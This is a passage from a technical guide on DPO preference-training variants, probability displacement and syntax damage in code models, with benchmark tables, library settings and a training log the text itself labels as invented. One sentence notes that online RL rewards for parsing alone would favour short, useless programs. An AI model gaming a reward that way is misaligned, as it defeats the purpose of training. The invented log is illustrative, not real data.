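The next table applies them to the earlier example, in which the chosen response starts at −20, the rejected one starts at −22, and the margin ends at 32. Beta is 0.1, λ is 5, f is 0.95 and ρ is 0.5. The last row is DPO with a behaviour-cloning term that is divided by 200 tokens and weighted by an α of 1.

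| Loss | Ends at −14 and −48 | Ends at −26 and −60 | Ends at −100 and −134 | Overlap limit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |
| DPOP | 0.040 | 0.598 | 36.8 | 1, then 6 if the chosen response falls |
| APO-up | 0.477 | 1.077 | 8.04 | 2 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.045 | 0.048 | 0.069 | 1.05 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.414 | 0.993 | 7.93 | 2 |
| DPO with the term | 0.110 | 0.170 | 0.540 | 1.1 |

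The overlap limit is the largest overlap ratio, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩/‖g_w‖², at which the chosen response still gains probability. If a loss pushes the chosen response up with weight A and the rejected one down with weight B, the limit is A/B. Every variant ranks the three outcomes correctly, but DPO-Shift barely separates them.

**DPOP**, the variant from *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was in the reference model. In the middle column, the chosen response has lost 6, so the penalty is 5 × 6 = 30 and only 2 of the margin is left. Above the reference probability, DPOP is identical to DPO. If a pair's overlap ratio is between 1 and 6, training therefore lowers the chosen response's probability when it is above the reference value and raises it when it is below, which keeps it roughly where it started. Cho and colleagues saw this in a toy test with four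 prompts, where DPOP stopped the chosen responses from losing probability but hardly raised the probability for one prompt. A behaviour-cloning term would have kept pushing that probability up.

The penalty is inside the sigmoid, so a further fall in the rejected response's probability can offset it. If the rejected response ends at −90 instead of −60, the loss returns to 0.040 even though the chosen response is still at −26. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPOP makes DPO's bad solutions harder to reach but does not remove them.

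Anchored preference optimisation (APO) is a family of losses that let a developer specify whether the chosen response should gain probability. One version, APO-up, adds a reward for making the chosen response more likely than it was at the start of training. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) used APO-up to teach Gemma 2B, a small model, the meaning of an invented word. They trained only the vector that represents this word. In early runs, both responses in each pair lost probability and the model's text degenerated, so displacement can occur even when training changes a single vector.

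Hewitt and colleagues report that APO-up made training much more stable, but they give no figures comparing it with DPO. The added term works much like behaviour cloning, except that it weakens as the chosen response gains probability. With β at 0.1, its weight is 0.05 at the start, 0.088 if the response's log-probability has fallen by 20, and 0.012 if it has risen by 20. The behaviour-cloning term in the table has a constant weight of 0.005, or 1 without the division by length. APO-up is therefore less likely to keep training on a response that the model already reproduces well. It needs no extra computation, but β controls both terms of the loss, so a developer can adjust the added term separately only by giving it its own weight.

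*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term by a number f slightly below 1. The paper proves that, after one training step, this changes the chosen response's log-probability relative to DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times the inner product of the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. In a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, the inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs in UltraFeedback's test set. Relative to DPO, a smaller f raises the chosen response's log-probability for those pairs and lowers it for the others. It also usually narrows the margin between the chosen and rejected responses.

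After training with f at 0.95, the model had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen responses in the test set, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability of a token, so these figures correspond to about 22% and 5% per token. The gains in quality were less consistent. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4o, the Llama model scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9, and 6.12 with f at 0.5. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed f did better than DPO, but gradually raising f from 0.95 to 1 did.

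Yang and colleagues also tried an f of 1.05, which pushes the rejected response down slightly harder than plain DPO, where f is 1. The Llama model soon began to produce unreadable text, so plain DPO seems to have been close to collapse on these pairs. That would explain why a small reduction in f had such a large effect on perplexity, even though f hardly changes the loss in the table.

**Bounded DPO**, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the rejected response can add to the margin, whereas DPO sets no limit. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained model's probability, with weight ρ, and the reference model's, with weight 1 − ρ. The mixture can't fall below 1 − ρ times the reference probability, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. With ρ at 0.5, the rejected response can add at most log 2, or about 0.69, to the margin.

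This also protects the chosen response. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, Δ_w must be at least log(1 − ρ), so with ρ at 0.5 the response keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a dataset with one pair. In ordinary training, an update for one pair can raise the loss on another, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the response as a whole, so the probability of a closing bracket could still fall from 0.99 to 0.0001, a drop of 9.2 in log-probability, if the other tokens together gained at least 8.5.

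Bounded DPO behaves much like a supervised term, though it doesn't include a separate one. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5, the downward push on it is less than 1% as strong as the upward push on the chosen response. Almost all further progress has to come from raising the chosen response's probability, so the quality of that response matters nearly as much as it does with behaviour cloning. As in APO-up, the upward push weakens as the chosen response gains probability.

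Cho and colleagues compared the losses on the IFEval benchmark of checkable instructions and on GSM8K:

| Training | IFEval strict score, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval strict score, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.6% | 71.2% | 27.5% |
| DPO with the term | 25.2% | 72.4% | 26.9% |
| DPOP | 25.8% | 71.1% | 29.0% |
| Bounded DPO | 26.6% | 73.5% | 30.0% |

Bounded DPO came first in all three columns, by 0.8 to 1.1 points over the next best loss. With one run per configuration, those leads are too small to settle which loss is best. The losses differed more clearly in the 100-pass experiment, where DPOP and bounded DPO ended with KL divergences of 240 and 177 from the reference model, well below the other two. Training the smaller model on UltraFeedback took 6 hours and 10 minutes with DPO, DPOP or bounded DPO, and two minutes longer with the behaviour-cloning term. The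 main drawback of bounded DPO is therefore the need to choose ρ, though every value that Cho and colleagues tested did better than DPO.

### Holding the pair's total probability constant

Im and colleagues add a penalty that depends on both responses. Let p_w be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the chosen response, and p_l the same for the rejected one. The penalty is:

$$\gamma\left(\log\frac{p_w+p_l}{p_w^{\text{ref}}+p_l^{\text{ref}}}\right)^2$$

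Here γ is a positive weight. The penalty is zero when the total probability of the two responses is the same as in the reference model. DPO determines only the ratio of the two probabilities, and the penalty constrains their sum, so the two terms together determine both probabilities. The combined method, called N-DPO, also divides the log-probabilities in the DPO part by response length.

If both responses in the running example have 200 tokens and γ is 1, the penalty is 0.002 when they end at −14 and −48, and 0.227 when they end at −100 and −134. The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the start of training, so unlike a behaviour-cloning term, it has no effect until the total changes. It then pushes the total back towards its starting value. If both responses have lost probability, it raises both and pushes hardest on the least likely tokens, so a closing bracket whose probability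 has collapsed would be among the first tokens to recover.

The penalty also restrains the downward push on the rejected response. In the example, the geometric means for the chosen and rejected responses start at 0.905 and 0.896. Even if the chosen response became certain, a penalty would apply once the rejected one fell below 0.80 per token, a log-probability of about −44. The outcome with the chosen response at −14 and the rejected one at −48 therefore already incurs a small penalty.

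Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length:

| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
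| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

In this comparison, the supervised term seriously harmed two of the three models. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also ranked the chosen response above the rejected one in only 38% of UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the supervised loss seems to have interfered with the preference loss. The supervised term trained the model to copy answers from UltraFeedback, which come from various chatbots and may have been worse than the model's own. A lower α or better chosen responses might have avoided the damage.

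Across seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the supervised term raised Mistral's average by 3.9 points, while N-DPO lowered it by 1.0. On Llama, N-DPO raised the average by 3.0 points and the supervised term raised it by 0.5. N-DPO adds a weight to tune, and Im and colleagues did not test it on code or format.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A developer can also leave some tokens out of the loss. If δ_i is the change in token i's log-probability since the reference model, and M_i is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest, the margin becomes:

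$$m=\sum_i M_i^{w}\,\delta_i^{w}-\sum_j M_j^{l}\,\delta_j^{l}$$

Four methods fill in the mask differently:

| Method | Tokens that count in the chosen response | Tokens that count in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | All except header and termination tokens | All except header and termination tokens |
| Ling's format stage | Only format | Only format |
| Syntax-tree splitting | One block of code | One block of code |
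| Target-DPO | All | Only lines that differ from the chosen program |

Meta's mask for Llama 3 stops the DPO loss from raising and lowering the probability of the same termination token at once. However, updates for the other tokens still change the parameters that the model uses to predict when to stop, and nothing in the masked loss corrects those changes. A behaviour-cloning term that covers every token would correct them, which may be why Meta used both. Masking adds almost no computation, but the developer has to know in advance which tokens are at risk. That is easy for a chat format's special tokens and harder for brackets or indentation, where a mistake is sometimes what makes a program worse.

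The Ling developers did the reverse in their separate round of DPO on format. In the pairs that *Every FLOP Counts* describes, the two responses had identical reasoning but different formatting, and the loss covered only the parts that concerned format. This kept training from penalising sound reasoning in a badly formatted answer. The benchmarks below take formatting requirements into account:

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | DPO, then format stage |
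|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 64.8% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| CMATH | 94.7% | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| MATH | 79.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| GaoKao | 51.7% | 57.1% | 63.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 44.3% | 43.4% | 44.9% |
| Minerva Math | 40.8% | 40.1% | 41.2% |

The format stage raised all seven scores. DPO had done slightly worse than SFT on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, and the format stage more than made up the loss. The largest gain, 6.6 points on GaoKao, is probably only about six questions, because the three GaoKao percentages fit a test of 91 questions. The developers attribute the gains to fewer formatting errors but do not report how many answers had such errors before and after. The method needs both pairs that differ only in form and a way to mark the formatted parts.

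### Training on one part of a program

DPO on whole programs also lowers the probability of correct code that follows a mistake. Ren and colleagues avoid this with StructureCoder, which trains on one block at a time:

1. Parse a correct program into its syntax tree, which shows how the code divides into nested blocks.
2. Remove one `if`, `for` or `while` block, or a whole function.
3. Have the model write the missing block five times, given the code before and after it.
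4. Put each version back into the program and run the tests.
5. Pair an incorrect version with the correct version closest to it, and apply the DPO loss only to the block.

Training starts with short blocks and moves on to longer ones. The loss excludes the code after the block, so a mistake inside the block no longer causes training to lower the probability of that code. Training can still lower the probability of tokens that follow the mistake within the block. The loss also has no supervised term, and the chosen block can still lose probability.

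These are the shares of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct solved in one attempt after training on APPS:

| Training | HumanEval | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.7% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| DPO on whole programs | 74.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| The same, with more passes over the data | 66.5% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| StructureCoder | 75.6% | 9.9% | 10.8% |
| StructureCoder, with the loss also on the code after the block | 77.4% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

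The third row also shows DPO making a model worse at code. Splitting programs produces more training examples, so Ren and colleagues gave DPO extra passes to match the total. The DPO-trained model's APPS score fell to about a quarter of the starting model's. They attribute the drop to overfitting and do not report how many of the programs parsed.

The last row isolates the effect of penalising correct code after a mistake. Including that code in the loss lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 2.6 points but raised the HumanEval score by 1.8 points, or three problems. The penalty therefore seems to do modest harm on hard problems. Much of StructureCoder's advantage may come from having more varied pairs. The method requires programs with tests and a model that is good at filling gaps in code, an ability that many models lose during SFT.

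Wu and colleagues keep the whole program in view but restrict the downward push. Target-DPO compares the two programs line by line and finds the longest sequence of lines that they share in the same order. Every other line of the rejected program counts as part of the error. With p again for the shared beginning, a_w and a_l for the differing lines, and s for the shared ending, the margin is:

$$m=\Delta(p)+\Delta(a_w\mid p)+\Delta(s\mid p,a_w)-\Delta(a_l\mid p)$$

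Unlike in ordinary DPO, the shared code appears in the loss only with a plus sign, so training raises its probability directly. The loss therefore includes a kind of behaviour cloning. This may also explain why the model lost basic coding ability when Wu and colleagues limited the positive term to the differing lines as well. That change removed the only part of the loss that raised the probability of the rest of the program.

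Target-DPO's built-in push fades as the margin grows, and a large fall in the probability of the faulty lines can still compensate for a fall elsewhere. A separate supervised term has neither limit. Target-DPO also works by lines, so in the earlier `mean` function the penalty would cover all of the faulty line `total = v`, including its indentation and variable names.

StarCoder2-15B, a base model, solved 46.3% of HumanEval before training, 51.8% after DPO and 70.7% after Target-DPO. On the code-completion version of BigCodeBench, DPO lowered its score from 38.4% to 27.3%, while Target-DPO raised it slightly, to 39.7%. Most of the work is in preparing the data. GPT-4o had up to five rounds to repair each program, and filtering then cut the dataset from 104,000 examples to 59,000. The filters removed pairs that differed only in comments, whitespace or other formatting, so a model learns very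 little about form from this dataset.

### Choosing different pairs

On-policy sampling, which draws both responses in a pair from the model being trained, avoids very unlikely rejected responses and provides chosen ones already in the model's own style. In the maths experiments by Yan and colleagues, such pairs gave the best result for both Baichuan2 models. However, the developer has to generate and judge new responses for each model, and ideally again as training proceeds. If the model rarely solves a problem, there may be no correct response to choose. On-policy sampling also doesn't make the two responses less alike.

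**CHES filtering.** The CHES score uses the model's hidden states to measure how similar the preferred and dispreferred responses are. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version to remove the pairs most likely to cause displacement before running DPO. In their safety experiment, the model then kept more of its refusals. Filtering prevents harmful updates that a behaviour-cloning term would have to counteract, and scoring the pairs takes little compute.

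For code, the filter would tend to remove pairs of nearly identical programs first, even though those pairs show most precisely what is wrong with a program. Their hidden states are nearly identical, so they score close to zero, whereas most pairs of dissimilar responses score well below zero. Masking the shared code keeps the nearly identical pairs in the dataset.

**SFT on both responses.** Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeezing effect by running SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but it makes the SFT stage longer and briefly trains the model to write worse answers. If the rejected programs contain syntax errors, the model will also learn those errors, which DPO then has to remove. The method seems safer when every rejected response is well-formed.

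In the text-to-SQL experiments, DPO was more stable when the model wrote out its reasoning before the query. This may be because two pieces of reasoning can differ in many places, so less of the training signal falls on the query's tokens, though that explanation is untested. However, the model then has to write about nine times as many tokens per answer, which makes it slower every time it is used.

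When the Ling developers added more responses, sampled at different temperatures, to prompts already in their dataset, performance fell slightly. They concluded that new prompts were more useful.

### Pairs that contrast form

DPO can reduce malformed output when the preference pairs target it. Pairs usually contrast a better answer with a worse one, and any difference in form is incidental. Ling's format stage used pairs that kept the reasoning constant and varied the form. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, used degenerate output as the rejected response in DPO, and the model then produced less of it.

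In the Verilog experiments, however, using designs with syntax errors as the rejected responses cancelled the gains from DPO. The outcomes probably differ because a design with one missing semicolon is almost entirely correct, so most of the penalty falls on good code, whereas output that has collapsed into repetition or nonsense contains little worth protecting. For an isolated syntax error, a developer could combine the two ideas by using the broken program as the rejected response and masking everything outside the error. None of the code studies tested that combination on syntax errors.

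Preference pairs train a model only on the contrasts that their selection rule rewards. Preference training for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a Cantonese language model, halved the number of reasoning blocks that never closed. Yet in one subtask, 29 of 84 answers lacked the required option letter. The rule for choosing pairs did not check whether a response followed its instructions, so an answer with no letter could still be the chosen one. A behaviour-cloning term would not have solved this, because it would have trained the model to copy those answers. The pairs need to be checked for the required format before training with any of these losses.

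### Remedies outside DPO

In online reinforcement learning, a parser or a set of tests can supply the reward for what the model writes during training. For example, a program might get a reward of 0 if it does not parse, 0.1 if it parses but fails its tests, and 1 if it passes. If the model starts leaving brackets open, those programs appear among its samples and get 0, so training discourages the fault. DPO on a fixed dataset never trains on such programs. On CodeContests, where DPO collapsed, PPO improved on SFT. Online training requires generating and running many programs, and it has more settings to tune. The model also learns to satisfy whatever the reward checks, so a reward for parsing alone would favour short, useless programs.

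Grammar-restricted decoding leaves the model unchanged and limits what it can write. At each step, software works out which tokens could continue a valid program, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that after `print(total` the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.60, the comma 0.01 and the end of the reply 0.39. The grammar rules out stopping there, so the bracket's probability rises to 0.60/0.61, or 98%.

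A reply that reaches its natural end is certain to follow the grammar, but it can still fail when it runs. A reply can also break off at a length limit. The model's probabilities also remain damaged. If DPO has cut the bracket's probability to 0.0001 and left the comma at 0.01, the software will choose the comma about 99% of the time, and the model will keep adding arguments that the program does not need.

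## Detecting the failure and setting the weight

DPO training software normally reports the loss, the margin and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. All three depend only on the gap between the two responses, so they can all improve while the chosen response becomes less likely.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a real log of this kind. GPT-2 Medium trained for 1,000 passes on 100 pairs of chatbot answers, with these average log-probabilities:

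| Pass | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen answers lost 61 and the rejected ones lost 178, so the margin grew by 117. Preference accuracy is even less informative than the margin, because a pair counts as correct whenever its margin is above zero.

Measuring the same numbers on held-out pairs does not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared DPO models' preference accuracy with their win rate (how often their answers beat a baseline's) and found little or no correlation. The same was true of the loss. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), checkpoints with a higher evaluation loss tended to have better win rates, so stopping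 at the lowest loss picked a worse model. One reason, given in *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that a model can rank the responses in the data better while shifting probability to bad responses outside it.

The margin does not level off on its own, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) confirms with a model of its growth.

### What to measure instead

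The simplest check is to log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, since the trainer already computes both. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated 16 DPO configurations on airline, retail and banking tasks. For choosing a checkpoint, an increase in the likelihood of the chosen responses relative to the reference model mattered more than the size of the margin or accuracy. One overfitted configuration scored only 0.01 on the banking tasks. But a fall in the chosen log-probability is only a warning, because experiments by Yin and colleagues suggest that code scores can improve despite it.

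A second check covers structural tokens: closing brackets, indentation, closing tags and the end-of-turn token. The developer compares the log-probability that the trained model gives each one in held-out chosen responses with the reference model's. It is better to count the tokens whose log-probability fell sharply than to average the changes, because an average can hide the problem. If one closing bracket in 20 drops from a probability of 0.99 to 0.01 and the rest stay the same, the average log-probability falls by only 0.23.

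Both checks use text that already exists, so they can miss errors that occur only after the model has made a mistake of its own. For that, the developer has to sample new responses at every checkpoint and record:

- the share that parse, and for SQL or Verilog the share that execute or compile
- the average length
- the share that reach the length limit, which rises if the model stops writing its end-of-turn token

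The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same throughout. It helps to sample once with the settings planned for real use and once without restrictions, because unrestricted sampling exposes smaller losses of probability. The starting model needs the same tests to provide a baseline parse rate for comparison with later results.

### An invented training log

The numbers in this log are invented. A model trains on pairs of programs with β at 0.1. Every 100 steps, the developer samples one program of at most 1,024 tokens for each of 500 held-out prompts.

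| Measure | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | −40 | −41 | −44 | −53 | −72 |
| Rejected log-probability | −44 | −52 | −66 | −95 | −146 |
| Margin | 0 | 7 | 18 | 38 | 70 |
| DPO loss at that margin | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.153 | 0.022 | 0.001 |
| Preference accuracy | – | 84% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| Closing brackets with probability below 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
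| Average output length in tokens | 204 | 204 | 211 | 257 | 357 |
| Samples that reach the length limit | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Samples that parse | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 88.0% | 61.0% |
| Samples that pass their tests | 50.0% | 53.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 36.0% |

The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 200. It passes the most tests, and it produces four fewer programs that parse than the starting model, a difference that could easily be chance. By step 300 the parse rate has dropped nine points, although the loss, margin and preference accuracy have all improved. Stopping at step 100, when the chosen log-probability first fell, would have been too early.

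Among the programs that parse, the share that pass their tests rises from 51% at the start to 60% at step 300. The model is still learning something useful from the pairs at that point, so a second run with a behaviour-cloning term might keep the gain without the syntax errors. The developer could also test more often between steps 200 and 300 to find where the damage begins.

It helps to choose a stopping rule before training. For example, the developer might stop when the parse rate is more than two percentage points below the starting model's at two checkpoints in a row, then return to the last checkpoint before the drop. With 500 samples and a parse rate of 98%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, so a stricter rule would often stop training because of noise.

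### A high score on broken code

A score based on a language model's judgement can fail to reflect even severe syntax damage. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two further-trained versions of it on 421 short Python problems. Both versions were trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO, one with rewards from tests and the other with rewards from a judge model.

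The first run had 32 answers per problem and the second had 128. An answer was invalid if it contained no code or code that Python could not parse. Pass@32 is the estimated chance that the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepts at least one of 32 answers.

| Model | Invalid, first run | Invalid, second run | Judge's Pass@32, first run | Judge's Pass@32, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
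| Before GRPO | 0.39% | 0.40% | 95.96% | 96.10% |
| GRPO with rewards from tests | 0.42% | 63.04% | 95.72% | 92.70% |
| GRPO with rewards from a judge | 0.42% | 66.90% | 96.67% | 93.95% |

Roughly two-thirds of the trained models' answers became invalid, but the judge's score fell by only about three points. Over 98% of the failures involved an extra or mismatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The judge read each answer alongside a reference solution but did not run it, and it accepted 61% of the invalid answers from the model trained on a judge's rewards.

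Allowing many attempts hid the damage further, because a problem counts as solved if the judge accepts any one answer. The judge scored that model 16.0 points below the original with one attempt per problem, but the difference was only 0.7 points with 128 attempts. When Fetanat ran the same answers against tests, the difference at 128 attempts was still 15.9 points. A single-attempt score therefore detects the failure better than a many-attempt score, and a parser detects it better than either. In a controlled check, adding one extra bracket to about 60% of the original model's answers cut the parse rate from 99.5% to 39.9%, but lowered the judge's Pass@32 by only 0.24 points.

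Output length was a weaker signal than parse failure. A random answer from the model trained on a judge's rewards was longer than one from the original model 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The same comparison for parse failure, counting ties as half, gave 83%. Only one of the trained model's 36,051 invalid answers appeared to be cut off at the length limit, so counting answers that reach the limit would have missed this fault.

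The surviving records do not show whether the cause was a corrupted checkpoint, a changed chat template, a different tokeniser or something else. The models were trained with GRPO and their first-run answers were fine, so the study is evidence only about detecting the failure and does not show that preference training breaks syntax.

It also suggests ruling out a software fault before blaming the DPO loss. A developer can save a checksum of each checkpoint along with the tokeniser, chat template and sampling settings. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the checkpoints had different tokeniser settings, so the researchers compared the token numbers for 6,024 strings and found them identical.

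### Choosing alpha

The effect of α depends on whether the software sums or averages log-probabilities in each part of the loss. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of β/2. The table compares the supervised push with that one, where n is the number of tokens in the chosen response:

| DPO part | Supervised part | Supervised push relative to DPO's | With α = 1, β = 0.1, n = 200 |
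|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | Averaged | 2α/(βn) | 0.1 |
| Summed | Summed | 2α/β | 20 |
| Averaged | Averaged | 2α/β | 20 |
| Averaged | Summed | 2αn/β | 4,000 |

Pang and colleagues used the combination in the first row. They tried α values between 0.25 and 2, chose 1, and kept it for every later round and dataset. They also tried β values from 0.05 to 1 and chose 0.1 for the grade-school maths problems, with a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷.

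*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. The sweep stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the weighted supervised loss roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the unweighted supervised loss must have been about 1.4, which is plausible for a chat answer only if the loss is averaged per token. With β at 0.1 and a 200-token answer, an averaged supervised loss weighted at 0.5 pushes the model only one-twentieth as hard as the DPO loss does, even though the two losses are about equal. AlpacaEval measures chat quality, so the best weight on it may be too small to protect syntax.

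A single α may not suit all the data. *Thomson* (2026) averages both parts of the loss over tokens and sets a separate weight for each collection of preference pairs, with large weights for collections that demand strict factual accuracy or a specific format. A developer with mixed data could give code pairs a higher weight than chat pairs, provided the chosen programs are good enough to copy.

α is probably too low if the chosen log-probability keeps falling after an early dip and the parse rate falls with it. Several signs suggest that it is too high:

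- The margin stops growing early, or the rejected responses gain probability along with the chosen ones.
- The chosen responses become likelier in the training pairs but less likely in held-out pairs, which indicates memorisation.
- The model solves no more problems than one that had only SFT on the chosen responses.
- Extra attempts at a problem help less than they did before training, because the answers have become too similar.

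Changing β changes the effect of α, and the direction depends on the margin. DPO's push on the chosen response has the weight βσ(−βm):

| β | At a margin of 0 | At a margin of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.004 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 with α fixed halves the relative strength of the supervised term at the start of training, but more than triples it at a margin of 20. A developer who changes β should therefore test α again.

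The learning rate scales both pushes equally, so it does not change their balance at a given margin. But a higher rate reaches wide margins in fewer steps, so the supervised term dominates for more of the run. It also makes each update larger, and the overlap condition holds only for small updates. If the parse rate collapses within a few dozen steps, lowering the learning rate is a sensible first move. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 70 times the rate Pang and colleagues used, but trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and stopped after 180 steps.

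Useful weights span orders of magnitude, so a first search can try widely spaced values, such as 0, 0.03, 0.3 and 3 with an averaged supervised loss. The developer then considers only the runs whose parse rate stays close to the starting model's, and picks the one that passes the most tests on held-out problems.

### Settings in NeMo RL and TRL

NVIDIA's NeMo RL and Hugging Face's TRL, two open-source training libraries, both support the term. The details below come from NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's DPO software:

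| | NeMo RL | TRL |
|---|---|---|
| How to add the term | Set `sft_loss_weight` above 0 | Add `"sft"` to the `loss_type` list |
| Default weight | 0, so the term is off | Off, but 1 once added, unless `loss_weights` sets another value |
| Supervised loss over tokens | Summed, unless `sft_average_log_probs` is on | Not documented |
| Change in chosen log-probability | `rewards_chosen_mean` | `rewards/chosen`, multiplied by β |

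Older versions of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* give the setting as `rpo_alpha`, which the current list of settings no longer includes.

In NeMo RL, the logged `sft_loss` is zero whenever the weight is zero, because the code skips the calculation. A developer comparing runs with and without the term could misread that zero as a perfect fit to the chosen responses. The developer can use `rewards_chosen_mean` for both runs instead. With β at 0.1, a value of −20 for this metric corresponds to −2 in TRL.

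Another risk is summing one loss over tokens while averaging the other. An example command in NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* sets the supervised weight to 0.1 and averages the DPO loss over tokens. If the supervised loss is still summed, its initial push is 400 times as strong as DPO's for a 200-token response with β at 0.1. A developer can catch this mismatch by checking both averaging settings in the configuration file before the run.

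Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends a weight of 1 to reproduce the loss of Pang and colleagues, which matches their paper only if TRL also averages the behaviour-cloning loss over tokens. For the method that Liu, Lu and colleagues derived from pessimism about rewards, the documentation gives a weight of 0.005 and a β of 0.01. Their formula applies a weight of κβ, or 0.00005, to a summed loss. The documentation's weight is equivalent for 100-token responses if TRL averages the loss, but 100 times too large if TRL sums it.

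To check whether the software sums or averages the loss over tokens, the developer can run the `"sft"` loss alone on one response and compare the result with both values calculated by hand. A second test with two responses of different lengths shows whether the software averages within each response or over all the tokens in the batch. Averaging over all the tokens gives long responses more weight.

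By default, TRL also cuts off each sequence after 1,024 tokens, so a long program loses its last lines and its end-of-turn token. Neither part of the loss then trains the model to finish that program. TRL also saves a checkpoint only every 500 steps by default. The text-to-SQL runs were all shorter than that, so they would have had no intermediate checkpoints.

Neither library's standard DPO metrics include a parse rate. Hugging Face's *Training customization* explains how to add a callback, which is the developer's own code that runs at set points during training. A callback can generate samples, parse them and stop the run. TRL also accepts custom evaluation metrics, but the example function receives the model's scores for existing text, so it is better suited to checking structural tokens than to measuring the parse rate.

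### A comparison that isolates the term

To find out whether the behaviour-cloning term protects format, a developer can train the same model twice, once with α at zero and once with the chosen value. Both runs need the same starting checkpoint, reference model, preference pairs, pair order, β, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The developer then samples from both models at the same training steps, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and compares their parse rates and test results.

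If the parse rate falls only in the run without the term, repeating both runs with a few random seeds would show whether the difference is reliable. If it holds in both runs, the term is unnecessary for format on that data, though it may still improve accuracy. If it falls in both, α may be too low, or the cause may be something the term doesn't address, such as malformed chosen responses or a faulty chat template. The log-probabilities of the chosen responses help distinguish these causes, because they should still fall if α is too low.

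A third run, with SFT on the chosen responses for the same number of steps, shows how much of any gain comes from supervised training alone. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference in parse rate as small as 98% versus 96% at the 5% significance level, each run needs about 1,100 independent samples.
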